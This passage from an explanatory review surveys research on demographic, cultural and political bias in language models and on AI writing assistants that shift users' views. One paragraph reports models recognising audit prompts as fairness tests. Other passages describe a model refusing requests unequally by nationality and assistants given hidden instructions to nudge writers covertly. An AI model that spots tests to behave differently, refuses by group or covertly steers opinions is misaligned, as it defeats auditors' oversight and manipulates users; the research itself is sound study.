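In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five models estimate salaries from 2,484 résumés, each written in twelve versions to cover two sexes and six ethnic groups. The models did this in two roles, as a regular recruiter and as a senior hiring expert. The average estimate was higher for the male versions in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98 to 2.82 per cent, but on a single résumé the difference could go either way. For GPT-4o mini as a regular recruiter, the average gap was $899, which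 would hardly look odd in any one estimate.

Reading a model's stated reasons doesn't reveal the skew. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked models to reason in writing before deciding whether to interview a candidate. The decisions differed by race and sex, but the written reasons sounded neutral throughout, so a reviewer who carefully checked each one would have found nothing to object to.

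### Skews that ran the other way

Auditors often expect models to repeat human patterns of discrimination, but models have repeatedly not done so. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, started from evidence that American doctors undertreat pain in minority patients and predicted that models would rate pain lower, and recommend strong opioids less often, for patients with black, Hispanic and other non-white names. In their larger study, which covered 17 models, none of 1,386 comparisons was significant after they corrected for the number of tests. When they corrected within a single model instead, the few significant differences favoured black patients.

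Gao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured white-sounding and male names. None of the thirteen later models favoured white-sounding names, and nine significantly favoured black-sounding ones, by up to 3 percentage points. Ten of twelve later models favoured women. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training pushed models away from the patterns in their original training text. That is plausible, but the audit included only one model from 2023 and did not test the effect of training directly.

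Karvonen and Marks found the largest gaps. The models they tested looked fair in a simple test with instructions not to discriminate. When the researchers added realistic details, such as the company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points. The gaps always favoured black over white candidates and women over men.

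The direction of a skew also depends on the task. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025) told models that the user was male or female and asked them to mark the user's answers to exam questions. Wherever there was a significant difference, the models marked women's answers correct more often, even when the answers were wrong. But when similarly labelled users asked what salary to request, the models often suggested much lower figures for women. The salary gap that Keita and colleagues found also favoured men, while several other audits found that models preferred to interview women.

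An auditor who tests only for the expected direction would therefore declare some of these models fair. The sample sizes above assume a two-sided test, which counts a large departure in either direction. Reviewers don't have that protection, so someone watching for discrimination against black applicants might well approve a model that discriminates against white ones. Reading more answers would help only if they counted both kinds of decision.

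### When the test produces the result

A gap between two sets of outputs may also come from how the auditor built the test. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a check of 9,450 audit prompts in 1,890 groups. The prompts within each group were supposed to differ only by race, but in 91 per cent of the groups other wording differed as well. Auditors can catch this with a short program that deletes the racial term from each prompt and checks whether the remaining texts match.

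Keita and colleagues had deliberately used different adjectives in the two versions, describing men as "decisive" and women as "empathetic", because people often describe them this way. To separate the effect of the adjectives from that of gender, they gave both versions of 300 résumés the same descriptions and changed only the name, title and pronouns. The male version still got higher estimates from three of four models in the recruiter role, but from only one of four in the expert role. Where they could detect this effect of gender alone, it accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the original gap.

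*Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes models choosing which of two names fits a sentence, such as one about a person who recently fought with a spouse. The models were between 2.5 and 22 times as likely to pick the first name as the second. The order of the names had a larger effect than gender, age, popularity or race.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, looked for such effects in five much newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, and asked for a rating, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking of four candidates. They planned 36 comparisons between racial groups. About two of these would be significant at the 5 per cent level by chance alone, and none remained significant after correction for this. Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.094 standard deviations.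 The largest demographic effect on ranking was 0.049, but the data are not enough to establish that the effect of being listed first is larger.

Evidence on the effect of prompt wording is mixed. Keita and colleagues cite an earlier audit in which acceptance rates shifted across 820 prompt templates. But Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, got similar results from three versions of their prompts. Some of their models favoured black and female candidates for jobs such as software engineering. Vohra and Ravikiran at first seemed to find that rewording the instructions reversed the racial gap. But the two groups had received different applications, and when each group received the same mix, the apparent effect shrank from −0.32 to −0.01. Changes in the task, or in the information the model is given about the employer, seem to matter more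 than paraphrases.

An audit's result also depends on how the auditor signals the user's race. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) ran 14.8 million prompts asking for medical, legal or salary advice. They conveyed race through a name, a dialect, an earlier conversation or an explicit statement, and measured how much each cue moved the answers. The shifts for black and white users correlated at about 0.98 when the type of cue was the same, but the shifts from different types of cue for users of one race correlated at only about 0.66. GPT-5.2's legal advice appeared to favour black users with some cues and to do the opposite with others.

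These correlations show that auditors who use only names learn little about how a model treats people who reveal their race in other ways. They don't rule out a consistent gap, because the two sets of shifts would still correlate perfectly if a model told every black user to ask for $1,000 less than a matching white user.

Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several cues, and Young and Matthews recommend using several names per group, so that the quirks of one name aren't mistaken for an effect of race. Young and Matthews also measure a noise floor, which is how often a model changes its answer when the prompt stays the same. They cite a clinical system that did so in 8.7 per cent of repeat runs. If swapping a patient's race changes 8 per cent of such a system's answers, the auditor can't yet attribute the changes to race.

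Finding no gap is informative only if the audit could have found one. Vohra and Ravikiran checked what their audit could detect by planting gaps of known size in their data. They measured a planted gap of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish one of 0.10 from zero. Young and Matthews' first study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in opioid decisions, which is far larger than the gaps in most hiring audits.

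Models may also recognise a test. When Vohra and Ravikiran put the same application under four names, the models ranked all four equal every time, and when asked what the request was for, they usually described it as a fairness or bias test. The researchers therefore also built lists of applications that differed in quality, balanced so that each race had each level of quality equally often. With these lists, the models mentioned a fairness test unprompted only 2 per cent of the time. This method hides the test because no single list contains a clean comparison between races, so the auditor can't see a racial gap in one list either.

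### Refusals that nobody scores

Most bias scores depend on what a model writes. Auditors often delete refusals before scoring, since "I can't assist with that request" has little content to judge. To examine what this leaves out, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, gave three small open models prompts about Americans and North Koreans with various mental health conditions. One set asked how the model would feel about situations such as renting the person a room, and the other asked what to do about matters such as housing assistance.

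Two of the models never refused. The third, Llama 3.1, refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans in the first set. In the second set, it refused 58 of 60 about North Koreans and 33 of 60 about Americans. Deleting the refusals removed this difference from the data.

Kashif and colleagues put the refusals back and ran every one through seven scoring tools, including word lists and LLM judges, but none identified the gap. The tools that could distinguish between responses generally scored a polite refusal as unbiased, so including refusals made the treatment of North Koreans look better. Without refusals, one judge flagged responses about North Koreans 2.38 times as often as those about Americans; with refusals included, the ratio fell to 2.03. One word list seemed to register the gap, but only because it contained the word "can", which the software had split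 off from "can't".

The judges were in much the same position as someone reading a single rejection letter from an employer. One judge did recognise some refusals as unequal service, but it applied the same reasoning to refusals about Americans. Because it saw only one response at a time, it could not tell which group the model refused more often.

Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting refusal rates for each group alongside the scores for completed answers. They also recommend counting answers that open with a disclaimer as a third category, because in their data these were more common for Americans. Refusals are easy to undercount. Twenty in the second set used a curly apostrophe in "can't", and a filter that matched only straight apostrophes would have given a ratio of 1.15 instead of 1.76. All the refusals came from one small model, so current assistants may well not share its pattern,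 but an auditor can't check this if refusals are deleted without being counted.

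## Whose culture does an assistant treat as normal, and who notices?

An auditor can test a model for bias by swapping the name on a résumé. That method rarely works for cultural defaults, because they mostly appear in answers to prompts that mention no culture to swap. Researchers instead compare what a model writes about one country or group with what it writes about another, or with what it writes when none is specified. They have repeatedly found American and Western defaults, but they have seldom asked whether people reading the output noticed them.

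### What writers leave out

A language model learns by predicting the next word of existing text, and writers leave out what their readers already know. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) describe the result, called reporting bias, in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*. In written English, "people murder" is more common than "people breathe", and "green banana" more common than "yellow banana". Kamath and colleagues explain the habit with the maxims of the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that speakers give as much information as the situation calls for and no more.

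People leave out the obvious even when describing a picture. Kamath and colleagues estimate that only 0.1 per cent of captions in LAION, a collection of about two billion captioned images from the web, include where one thing is in relation to another. Changing the instructions to caption writers for a set of photographs produced two to three times as many mentions of number and position, so writers will include the obvious if asked.

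Writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow, so a model that only counted word pairs would conclude that bananas are usually green. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, asked models for the typical colours of objects and found that very large ones, such as GPT-3, could overcome some of this bias. To answer "yellow", a model has to work out what readers assume when a text gives no colour. That inference is correct for bananas, but it may well lead a model to assume that a surgeon is a white man, because writers label the surgeons who aren't. Liu and colleagues tested only colours, so applying this to people is a guess, but it suggests that a more capable model won't necessarily have weaker social defaults.

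Humans also pick up defaults from what others leave unsaid. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) cites research in which blind people's beliefs about animal colours matched the incomplete information in sighted people's language.

Web text contains social defaults of this kind. Bailey, Williams and Cimpian (2022), in *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men*, analysed a corpus of more than 630 billion English words and found that "person" and "people" are used in contexts more similar to those of words for men than to those of words for women. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) recounts similar findings for images. CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, tended to match white and male faces with the plain label "person" and other faces with labels that added race or gender. When the image generator Stable Diffusion was prompted for "a person",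 its pictures most resembled light-skinned Western men. Researchers found all of these defaults by computing similarities, so the findings don't show whether a reader or viewer would have noticed them.

### Marked personas

A model that has learned which groups writers label may also write about those groups differently. *Marked Personas* (Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky, 2023) presents a way to measure such differences without a ready-made list of stereotypes.

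They first had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 describe imaginary people, using prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." Five racial or ethnic groups and three genders gave 15 combinations. With 90 descriptions of each combination from each model, they had 2,700 in all. They then took white people and men as the unmarked groups and looked for words that were much more common in descriptions of everyone else. For each word, the comparison is

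δ = ln[(*a* + *p*) / (*A* + *P* − *a* − *p*)] − ln[(*b* + *p*) / (*B* + *P* − *b* − *p*)]

*z* = δ / √[1/(*a* + *p*) + 1/(*b* + *p*)]

Here *a* and *b* are the word's counts in the marked and unmarked descriptions, and *A* and *B* are the total numbers of words in each. The term *p* is a starting count, based on how common the word is in the other descriptions, that keeps rare words from seeming important by chance. *P* is the sum of all the starting counts. In an invented example, "resilient" appears 30 times in 10,000 words about black people and 5 times in 10,000 words about white people, with *p* at 10 and *P* at 10,000. Then δ is 0.98 and *z* is 3.2, above the cut-off of 1.96. For a combined group such as black women, a word had to exceed the cut-off in comparisons with both white people and men.

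GPT-4 described an Asian woman as petite, with almond-shaped eyes full of "quiet strength and wisdom", and a white man as having pale skin that sometimes reddened in the sun. Words such as "culture", "heritage", "proud" and "traditional" distinguished descriptions of several non-white groups from those of white people. "Strength" and "resilience" were typical of descriptions of black women. A fixed word list would have missed much of this. GPT-3.5's descriptions of white people contained more words from a published list of black stereotypes than its descriptions of black people did, because the list included "tall" and "athletic".

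A standard sentiment-scoring tool classed none of the top words as negative, which may be why raters missed them. In a rating guide OpenAI had published for some earlier models, the criterion closest to stereotyping was whether an output "denigrates a protected class". Cheng and colleagues suggest that raters who applied it may have overlooked flattering stereotypes. That is plausible, but they had no data on what raters noticed, and the models they tested were not the ones the guide covered.

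The method also requires someone to decide beforehand which groups are unmarked. Every prompt names a group, even when the group is white men, so the method measures what a model adds when given a label, but not what kind of person it describes when a prompt says only "a surgeon".

Those models are now outdated, but the same words appear in newer ones. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) repeated the analysis on five open models from the Llama, OLMo and Gemma families in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*. "Resilience" again marked black personas, and "heritage" and "culture" marked non-white ones. Two of the largest models, with 70 and 27 billion parameters, did worst, and one of the smallest did best.

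Prompts that used a name such as "Ms. Garcia" produced fewer marked words than prompts that used the label "a Hispanic woman". Given English prompts to think of a Hispanic person, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo model wrote 98.8 per cent of the self-descriptions in another language. When the prompts used names instead of labels, it wrote none in another language. Much of the stereotyping seems to be a response to the label itself, so an auditor who uses only labels will overestimate how much of it users see.

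### Countries that need explaining

When a model explains some national cultures but not others, it is often a sign that the model treats the unexplained ones as normal. *CULTURE-GEN* (2024) counted how often models called something "traditional", as in "traditional Algerian cuisine", or explained in brackets what a dish was. The word "traditional" and the country's name, which an Algerian would have little need for when describing lunch, appeared most often in text about African and Asian cultures.

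Wan, Chen and Chang (2025), in *InsideOut*, used 4,000 prompts to have five models write interviews between a reporter and a local person in one of ten countries. In the American scripts, the reporter typically asked about personal choices and took shared knowledge for granted. In scripts set in China or Pakistan, the reporter asked about customs and the conflict between tradition and modernity. The researchers used an LLM judge, chosen for its agreement with two human annotators, to decide whether each reporter sounded like an insider or an outsider.

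| Model | United States | China | India | Papua New Guinea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.5% | 42.2% | 50.9% | 72.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% | 48.9% | 39.5% | 94.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.7% | 46.4% | 20.6% | 85.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.2% | 44.8% | 18.9% | 86.6% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 21.0% | 51.6% | 47.7% | 79.2% |

The percentages are the share of scripts written in an outsider's voice. The Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek both wrote as outsiders far more often about China than about the United States, and Qwen did so more often about China than about India. *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning* (2025) cites a similar result for models built for Arabic, which still leaned towards Western names and settings when tested in Arabic. A developer's nationality evidently doesn't determine whose culture a model treats as normal. But the Qwen and DeepSeek models in the table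 are small and old, and much larger Chinese models may behave differently.

More recent evidence comes from image generators. Commercial systems often rewrite a user's prompt before generating an image. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues, 2026) examines this step in DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT Image 1.5. The researchers submitted 280 everyday prompts, such as "a living room", first without a country and then with one, in a language spoken there. To score how strongly a system marked a country, they turned each pair of rewritten prompts into vectors and took one minus the cosine of the angle between them. A score of zero would mean that naming the country made no difference.

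The United States had the lowest scores, from 0.21 to 0.31, followed by Britain. Finland reached 0.47. Language may explain part of that difference, because the prompts without a country were in English and the Finnish ones were not. It less easily explains why, for Switzerland and the Nordic countries, the ten most distinctive added words, such as "snow" and "chalet", appeared in 77 to 96 per cent of prompts, including prompts about politics and advertising. Finland and Switzerland are rich European countries, so the default is narrower than "Western".

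Urman and colleagues then gave original and rewritten English prompts to two image models that don't rewrite prompts. Kangaroos became typical of the images of Australia, and pubs and cobblestones of the images of Britain, only with the rewritten prompts. India was a partial exception, because the image models added bindis and dhotis even with the original prompts.

People who use these systems through a website can't see the rewritten prompt. Someone who asks for a Finnish living room may notice the snow outside the window but has no way to know that the system added snow to the prompt. A user could therefore miss the source of a skew even if they neither share the default nor trust the machine.

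### What value surveys can measure

Researchers can also locate a model's default by asking it multiple-choice questions about values that people in many countries have answered, then finding the country whose answers are closest. Wan and colleagues cite four studies, published between 2022 and 2025, in which models defaulted to Western and especially American values unless the prompt specified a culture. This supports what the interview scripts show, but a survey records what a model picks from a list, and users mostly encounter its defaults in prose.

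The usual objection is that the answers depend on how researchers ask. Lutz and colleagues tested this with 100 questions from American opinion polls. They told each model to answer as a member of one of eight groups, and gave the instruction in nine formats. They then measured how far the model's distribution of answers was from the real group's, with random answering scoring 0.25. For the best model, the average distance ranged from 0.12 to 0.14 across formats and from 0.12 to 0.16 across groups, so changing the format moved the score about half as much as changing the group. This effect is modest, but it is large for anyone ranking countries with similar scores. Lutz and colleagues didn't vary the order of the answer options, which could add to the effect.

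The choice of score can matter more. Llama 3.3 70B did worse than random answering, although it was good at picking each group's majority answer. In 88 per cent of cases it put more than 99.9 per cent of its probability on one option. If 55 per cent of a group agree with a statement, a model that always agrees matches the majority but misses the 45 per cent who don't. So "closest to American values" could mean either that a model gives the most common American answer or that it reproduces the range of American opinion. The polls covered only American opinion, so they show how fragile the method is but can't show which country any model resembles.

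### Describing Diwali with an autocomplete

In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) tested what happens when people write with a model whose defaults differ from theirs. They recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans, who had each lived in only one country, through Prolific, a site for paid online studies. The groups differed on eight of ten values in a short survey, including tradition and conformity.

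Each participant wrote four texts in English of at least 50 words: one each about a favourite food, a favourite celebrity and a favourite festival or holiday, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. The study randomly assigned 36 Indians and 29 Americans to write with suggestions from GPT-4o, and 24 Indians and 29 Americans to write without them. When a writer with suggestions paused for a tenth of a second, GPT-4o offered up to ten words in grey, which the writer could accept with the Tab key or ignore by typing on. The instructions to GPT-4o named no country, but the first festival it suggested to Indian writers was always Christmas, and the first food was always pizza or sushi.

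With suggestions, Indians took an average of 180 seconds to write a text instead of 278, and Americans took 161 instead of 232. Indians accepted 25 per cent of the suggestions they saw per task, compared with 19 per cent for Americans. Suggestions supplied 53 per cent of the final text for Indians and 42 per cent for Americans.

The two groups' texts also became more alike. The average similarity between an Indian and an American text on the same topic rose from 0.48 to 0.54, out of a maximum of 1. With suggestions, Indians' writing moved 0.22 standard deviations towards the way Americans wrote unaided, while Americans' writing moved 0.12 towards the way Indians wrote unaided. A program trained to tell the two groups apart was right 90.6 per cent of the time without suggestions and 83.5 per cent with them. On the emails alone, which had no festivals or dishes to identify the writer's group,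 its accuracy fell from 82.9 to 60.0 per cent. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right 55 per cent of the time. Corrected grammar doesn't explain the change, because errors fell by a similar amount in both groups.

Some of these results are less certain than the significance tests suggest. The similarity test treated 2,784 pairs of unaided texts as independent, though only 53 people wrote the texts. Agarwal and colleagues also report that Indians edited suggestions in more of their tasks, 63.5 per cent against 59.4. To test this difference, they resampled the data 100 times and treated the results as 100 new observations. The spread of those results implies a standard error of about 6 points, so the 4-point difference could easily be due to chance.

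The texts themselves are more persuasive. One Indian writer, working unaided, described celebrating Diwali by worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family, lighting earthen lamps and worshipping cows. A text written with AI suggestions called Diwali the biggest festival in India, mentioned "traditional Indian breakfast items" and ended with gifts, happiness and warmth. An unaided text about biryani specified the Malabar style, nutmeg, raita and a date chutney. Another writer, using suggestions, praised the dish's rich flavours and aromatic rice. The assisted texts contain nothing false, but they describe Diwali and biryani as if to someone who has never come across them, much as the models in *CULTURE-GEN* explained Algerian food.

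Suggestions had less effect on what people chose to write about. Five of the 36 Indians who had suggestions wrote about Christmas, compared with three of the 24 who didn't. Sushi appeared in three texts written with suggestions and none written without. An Indian celebrity was chosen by 44 per cent of those with suggestions and 54 per cent of those without. With groups this small, all of these differences could be due to chance.

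The Indian writers mostly rejected the model's suggestions of Christmas but accepted its phrasing. They were not asked in the study what they had noticed, so they may have missed the foreign tone, or they may have seen that the wording was bland and accepted it to finish sooner. Matching defaults are not an obvious explanation, because these writers had different defaults from the model's and should have found its wording odd. Deference, or the convenience of ready-made wording in a second language, fits at least as well.

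A reviewer who compares a draft with its AI-assisted version may also miss the skew. *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?* (2026) examined how AI rewriting changes 1,490 texts in regional varieties of English, looking for words such as the Indian "prepone" (to move something earlier) and the Singaporean particle "lah". Rewriting can remove these words and keep the meaning, so a reviewer who checks only whether the meaning survived will approve the result.

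### Who noticed?

Studies show that the defaults exist, but very few researchers have given the same output to people who share a default and people who don't, and recorded what each group reports.

Baumler and Daumé (2026), in *When Stereotypes GTG*, had 414 people write short stories, some with single-word suggestions that either followed gender stereotypes or went against them, for example by making a doctor "he" or "she". Writers overrode the suggestions that went against stereotypes much more often. Even when every suggestion went against the stereotype, no scenario produced more stories against it than with it. Deference alone would not make writers override one kind of suggestion more than the other, so the result favours the matching account. But writers can override a word without noticing a skew. A writer who had a male president in mind from the start may have typed "he" without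 thinking about the software.

In *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), Gaba, Wall and colleagues showed 25 people stories that ChatGPT had written about a man, a woman, a non-binary person or just "a person", doing things such as buying a car, and asked what they noticed. The nine non-binary or transgender participants were the most critical, and some called the stories about non-binary people condescending. Women objected to shy and emotional heroines. Men had the fewest complaints, and one saw no wrong assumptions in a story about a woman. One non-binary participant said of the stories about men, "It would never give a trans character unless explicitly asked for it."

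That remark is a very clear case of someone outside a default noticing it. The rest of the evidence is less clear. Several men noticed that the stories about non-binary people dwelt on identity more than on the car, so people outside the group could see that kind of marking too. The interviewers also asked directly whether ChatGPT had made assumptions about gender, and for one prompt they showed all four versions together. Both make noticing easier than it is for a rater. The stories also came from GPT-3.5 in February 2024.

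The evidence on national culture is thinner still. People who know a culture can tell a tester what to look for. Farsi, Bali and colleagues (2025), in *PBBQ*, built a Persian test of stereotypes and found that some ran opposite to those in a widely used American test. For example, the American test implies that older people are more creative, while Persian speakers tend to think younger people are. They then asked 250 people which of 307 stereotypes they had heard or believed. Nawale, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *FairI Tales*, worked with Indian annotators and five sociologists to cover 85 castes, religions, regions and tribes. They found that models linked marginalised groups, such as Dalits, who were historically excluded as "untouchables", more with bad situations than with good ones. Tests designed around Western categories would not have measured this.

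But these contributors listed stereotypes from their own experience, and neither team tested whether they would notice the same stereotypes in a model's answers or whether Americans would miss them. Experiments at Penn State on racially skewed training data come closer to testing this, though they concern race rather than national culture. Agarwal and colleagues did not show the Diwali texts to Indian and American readers and ask what was odd about them.

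We can't safely assume that people from outside the default culture will notice it, since non-white players did no better than white ones in Hegarty's game with film stars. Agarwal and colleagues note that Indians on Prolific probably know American culture better than most Indians do. Raters whom a developer recruits in India through an English-language site could be just as familiar with it, and might find it normal for an assistant to describe Diwali in terms of gifts and family warmth.

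## Who sees political slant in an assistant's answers?

Researchers have seldom checked who notices an assistant's cultural defaults, but several teams have checked who sees political slant. They showed AI text to people whose political views they knew and asked whether it seemed slanted.

Older research on news suggests that whether people see slant depends on which side they are on. In 1985 the psychologists Robert Vallone, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students the same American television reports about the 1982 massacre in two Beirut refugee camps. Each group thought the reports were biased against its own side and expected the reports to turn neutral viewers against that side. The study was the first to demonstrate this pattern, known as the hostile media effect.

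If people read AI answers in the same way, Democrats will find a balanced answer too conservative and Republicans will find it too liberal. Write *s* for an answer's actual lean, counting left as positive, and *h* for how far partisanship shifts a reader's impression. A simple version of the effect is then

Democrats' rating = *s* − *h*

Republicans' rating = *s* + *h*

When an answer is balanced, *s* is zero and the two parties disagree about which way it leans. If *s* is larger than *h*, both parties see a lean to the left, but Republicans see a larger one. Communication researchers call this milder disagreement the relative hostile media effect.

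The matching account also predicts that Republicans will see more of a left lean in left-leaning answers than Democrats will, because Democrats overlook a lean they share. A strong version predicts that Democrats won't see the lean at all. A gap between the parties on left-leaning answers therefore fits both the matching account and the hostile media effect. Balanced answers would distinguish the two, because the hostile media effect predicts that each party will see a lean towards the other, while the matching account gives the parties no reason to differ when there is no lean to overlook.

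### Ten thousand Americans and 24 models

Sean Westwood of Dartmouth and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford studied how Americans perceive political slant in AI answers in 2025. They put 30 political questions, on subjects such as school vouchers, transgender rights and birthright citizenship, to 24 models from eight companies (Harrison 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*). Then 10,007 Americans made 180,126 evaluations, about 18 each (Polarization Research Lab, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*). They compared the answers head to head without knowing which model had produced them, so their opinions of Elon Musk or OpenAI could not directly affect their ratings.

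On 18 of the 30 questions, respondents from both parties thought nearly all the models' answers leaned left. Republicans saw a stronger lean than Democrats did, and saw one in models from all eight companies, compared with seven for Democrats. OpenAI's models had the largest perceived lean, four times that of Google's. Models from Musk's company xAI had the second largest, among both Democrats and Republicans.

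Harrison also reports that, averaged over all respondents, Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. This is hard to reconcile with Democrats seeing a slant at seven of eight companies, so the exact count deserves less weight than the general pattern. A later round of ratings, described by Hall in *AI's Political Architecture* (2025), supports that pattern. Democrats saw a left lean in three of five major models available in late summer 2025, and Republicans again saw more.

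These results count against the strong matching account, which predicts that Democrats would have found the answers balanced. They also rule out the strictest form of the hostile media effect, which predicts that Democrats would have reported a lean to the right. In terms of the formula, *s* was usually larger than *h*. The gap is consistent with a weaker matching account, in which sharing a lean makes it look smaller, but the relative hostile media effect explains the gap just as well.

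Party is also an imperfect measure of whether someone agrees with an answer. Most Americans support the death penalty, and one of the questions was whether the United States should abolish it. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba favoured abolition on the grounds that human life is always valuable, and respondents judged that answer left-leaning. Some of the Democrats who noticed the slant presumably support the death penalty, and under the matching account they should notice it.

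Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also instructed models to take a neutral stance. The resulting answers used more words such as "complex" and "sides". Respondents found them less slanted and of higher quality, and were more willing to use the models that wrote them. The Polarization Research Lab reports that the perceived lean fell most among Republicans. A developer can therefore reduce perceived slant with a simple instruction, though whether a political lean is always a fault is a separate question.

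In the later round, Democrats and Republicans each rated the quality of answers slanted towards their own party higher than the other party's respondents did, but both groups and independents preferred answers without a slant. If the raters who produce preference data felt the same and noticed slant as readily, their choices should have pushed models towards balance during training. The preference for unslanted answers may be partly circular, though, because a person who dislikes an answer for some other reason may also call it slanted.

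### Would they have noticed one answer on its own?

Paid raters also compare two answers, but developers usually ask them which is more helpful. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall asked about slant, and that alone may explain much of what people noticed. Participants in Nartker and colleagues' experiments also reported more when asked a specific question than when asked an open one.

Seeing two answers side by side could also help. The abolitionist answer did not mention victims' families or whether executions deter crime. A reader who sees it alone must think of these points unaided, and research on omission neglect suggests that many people won't. If the other answer covers both points, the gap is obvious. The second answer would work like a negative case in Hegarty's guessing game.

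But the comparison can't be the whole explanation. Most of the models leaned the same way, so many pairs must have contained two left-leaning answers, and comparing them wouldn't reveal arguments that both left out. The direct question about slant probably had a larger effect. Researchers could test this by showing some respondents one answer and others two, then asking half of each group about slant and the other half only for general comments.

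People who talked to only one chatbot, with nothing to compare it with, were less good at noticing slant. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024), 299 Democrats and Republicans used a version of GPT-3.5 that the researchers had instructed to be liberal, conservative or neutral. They discussed obscure topics, such as a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve, and then divided a city's budget between police, schools, veterans and welfare. When asked afterwards whether the model had been biased, 54 per cent of the Democrats who had used a biased version said yes, as did the same share of the Republicans.

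It's hard to judge how good this result is, because some people may call any chatbot biased when a researcher asks. Detection can only be measured against the share who called the neutral version biased. The 54 per cent also combines people who agreed with the chatbot's lean and people who didn't, so equal figures for the two parties aren't evidence that agreement makes no difference.

Democrats who used the conservative version moved an average of 5.5 per cent of the budget towards veterans and took 5.7 per cent from education. Fisher and colleagues found that the bias influenced people who recognised it about as much as people who didn't, but they warn that their sample may have been too small to detect a difference.

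### Writing with a slanted autocomplete

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) provide the best evidence on whether people miss a slant they agree with. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, they asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The rest received suggestions from GPT-3, which had hidden instructions to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. The suggestions appeared when a writer paused, as in Agarwal and colleagues' study, but were about two sentences long.

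The slant was overt. Independent judges found that 86 per cent of the full sentences GPT-3 suggested supported the intended side. Writers who used the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. In a survey afterwards, 45 per cent of those who had used the favourable assistant called social media good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who wrote unaided.

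The researchers then asked whether the suggestions had been "reasonable and balanced". Ten per cent of writers disagreed when the assistant had supported their own opinion, compared with 30 per cent when it had opposed their opinion. So people who already agreed with the assistant were about a third as likely to object to its bias, as the matching account predicts.

The true gap may be somewhat smaller. Jakesch and colleagues asked people only at the end what they had believed at the start, to avoid committing them to a position before they wrote. The assistant had shifted these recollections by 14 per cent of a standard deviation. Some people it had persuaded would therefore have remembered agreeing with it all along, and they were probably among the least likely to call it unbalanced. But a shift of that size is too small to explain a threefold difference. The wording of the question is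 also awkward, because someone could find a suggestion reasonable but not balanced.

More than half of the opposed writers also agreed that the suggestions were reasonable and balanced, which matching can't explain. Deference may have contributed, since only 15 per cent of opposed writers thought the assistant lacked knowledge or expertise.

Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, suggest another reason. They analysed logs from 1,291 writing sessions with a similar assistant and interviewed 19 people just after they had used it, playing back a recording of each person's session. Reading suggestions and deciding whether to accept them became a central part of the writing, often before people had worked out what they wanted to say. Writers judged a suggestion largely by whether they agreed with it, and they felt in full control because they could always edit the text.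 Someone who writes this way judges each sentence separately and has little reason to ask whether all the sentences argue for the same side. This is close to the aggregation account, except that the whole pattern appeared on one screen within a few minutes.

In the 2023 experiment, however, writers who agreed with the assistant were more likely to think it had inspired or changed their argument: 34 per cent thought so, compared with about 20 per cent of those who disagreed with it. Writers who agreed had also accepted more of its suggestions. Users can apparently know that an assistant influenced a text and still think its contributions were fair.

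### Warnings that failed and warnings that worked

Members of the same team extended the experiment to more political topics. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,582 people. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing. Some wrote unaided, some received suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favoured testing, and some read a fixed list of the AI's arguments before writing (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*).

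On a five-point scale, people who had the suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than people who wrote unaided. The list had a weaker effect, so the arguments alone don't account for the whole shift. Even the roughly 30 per cent who accepted none of the suggested words moved towards the AI's view.

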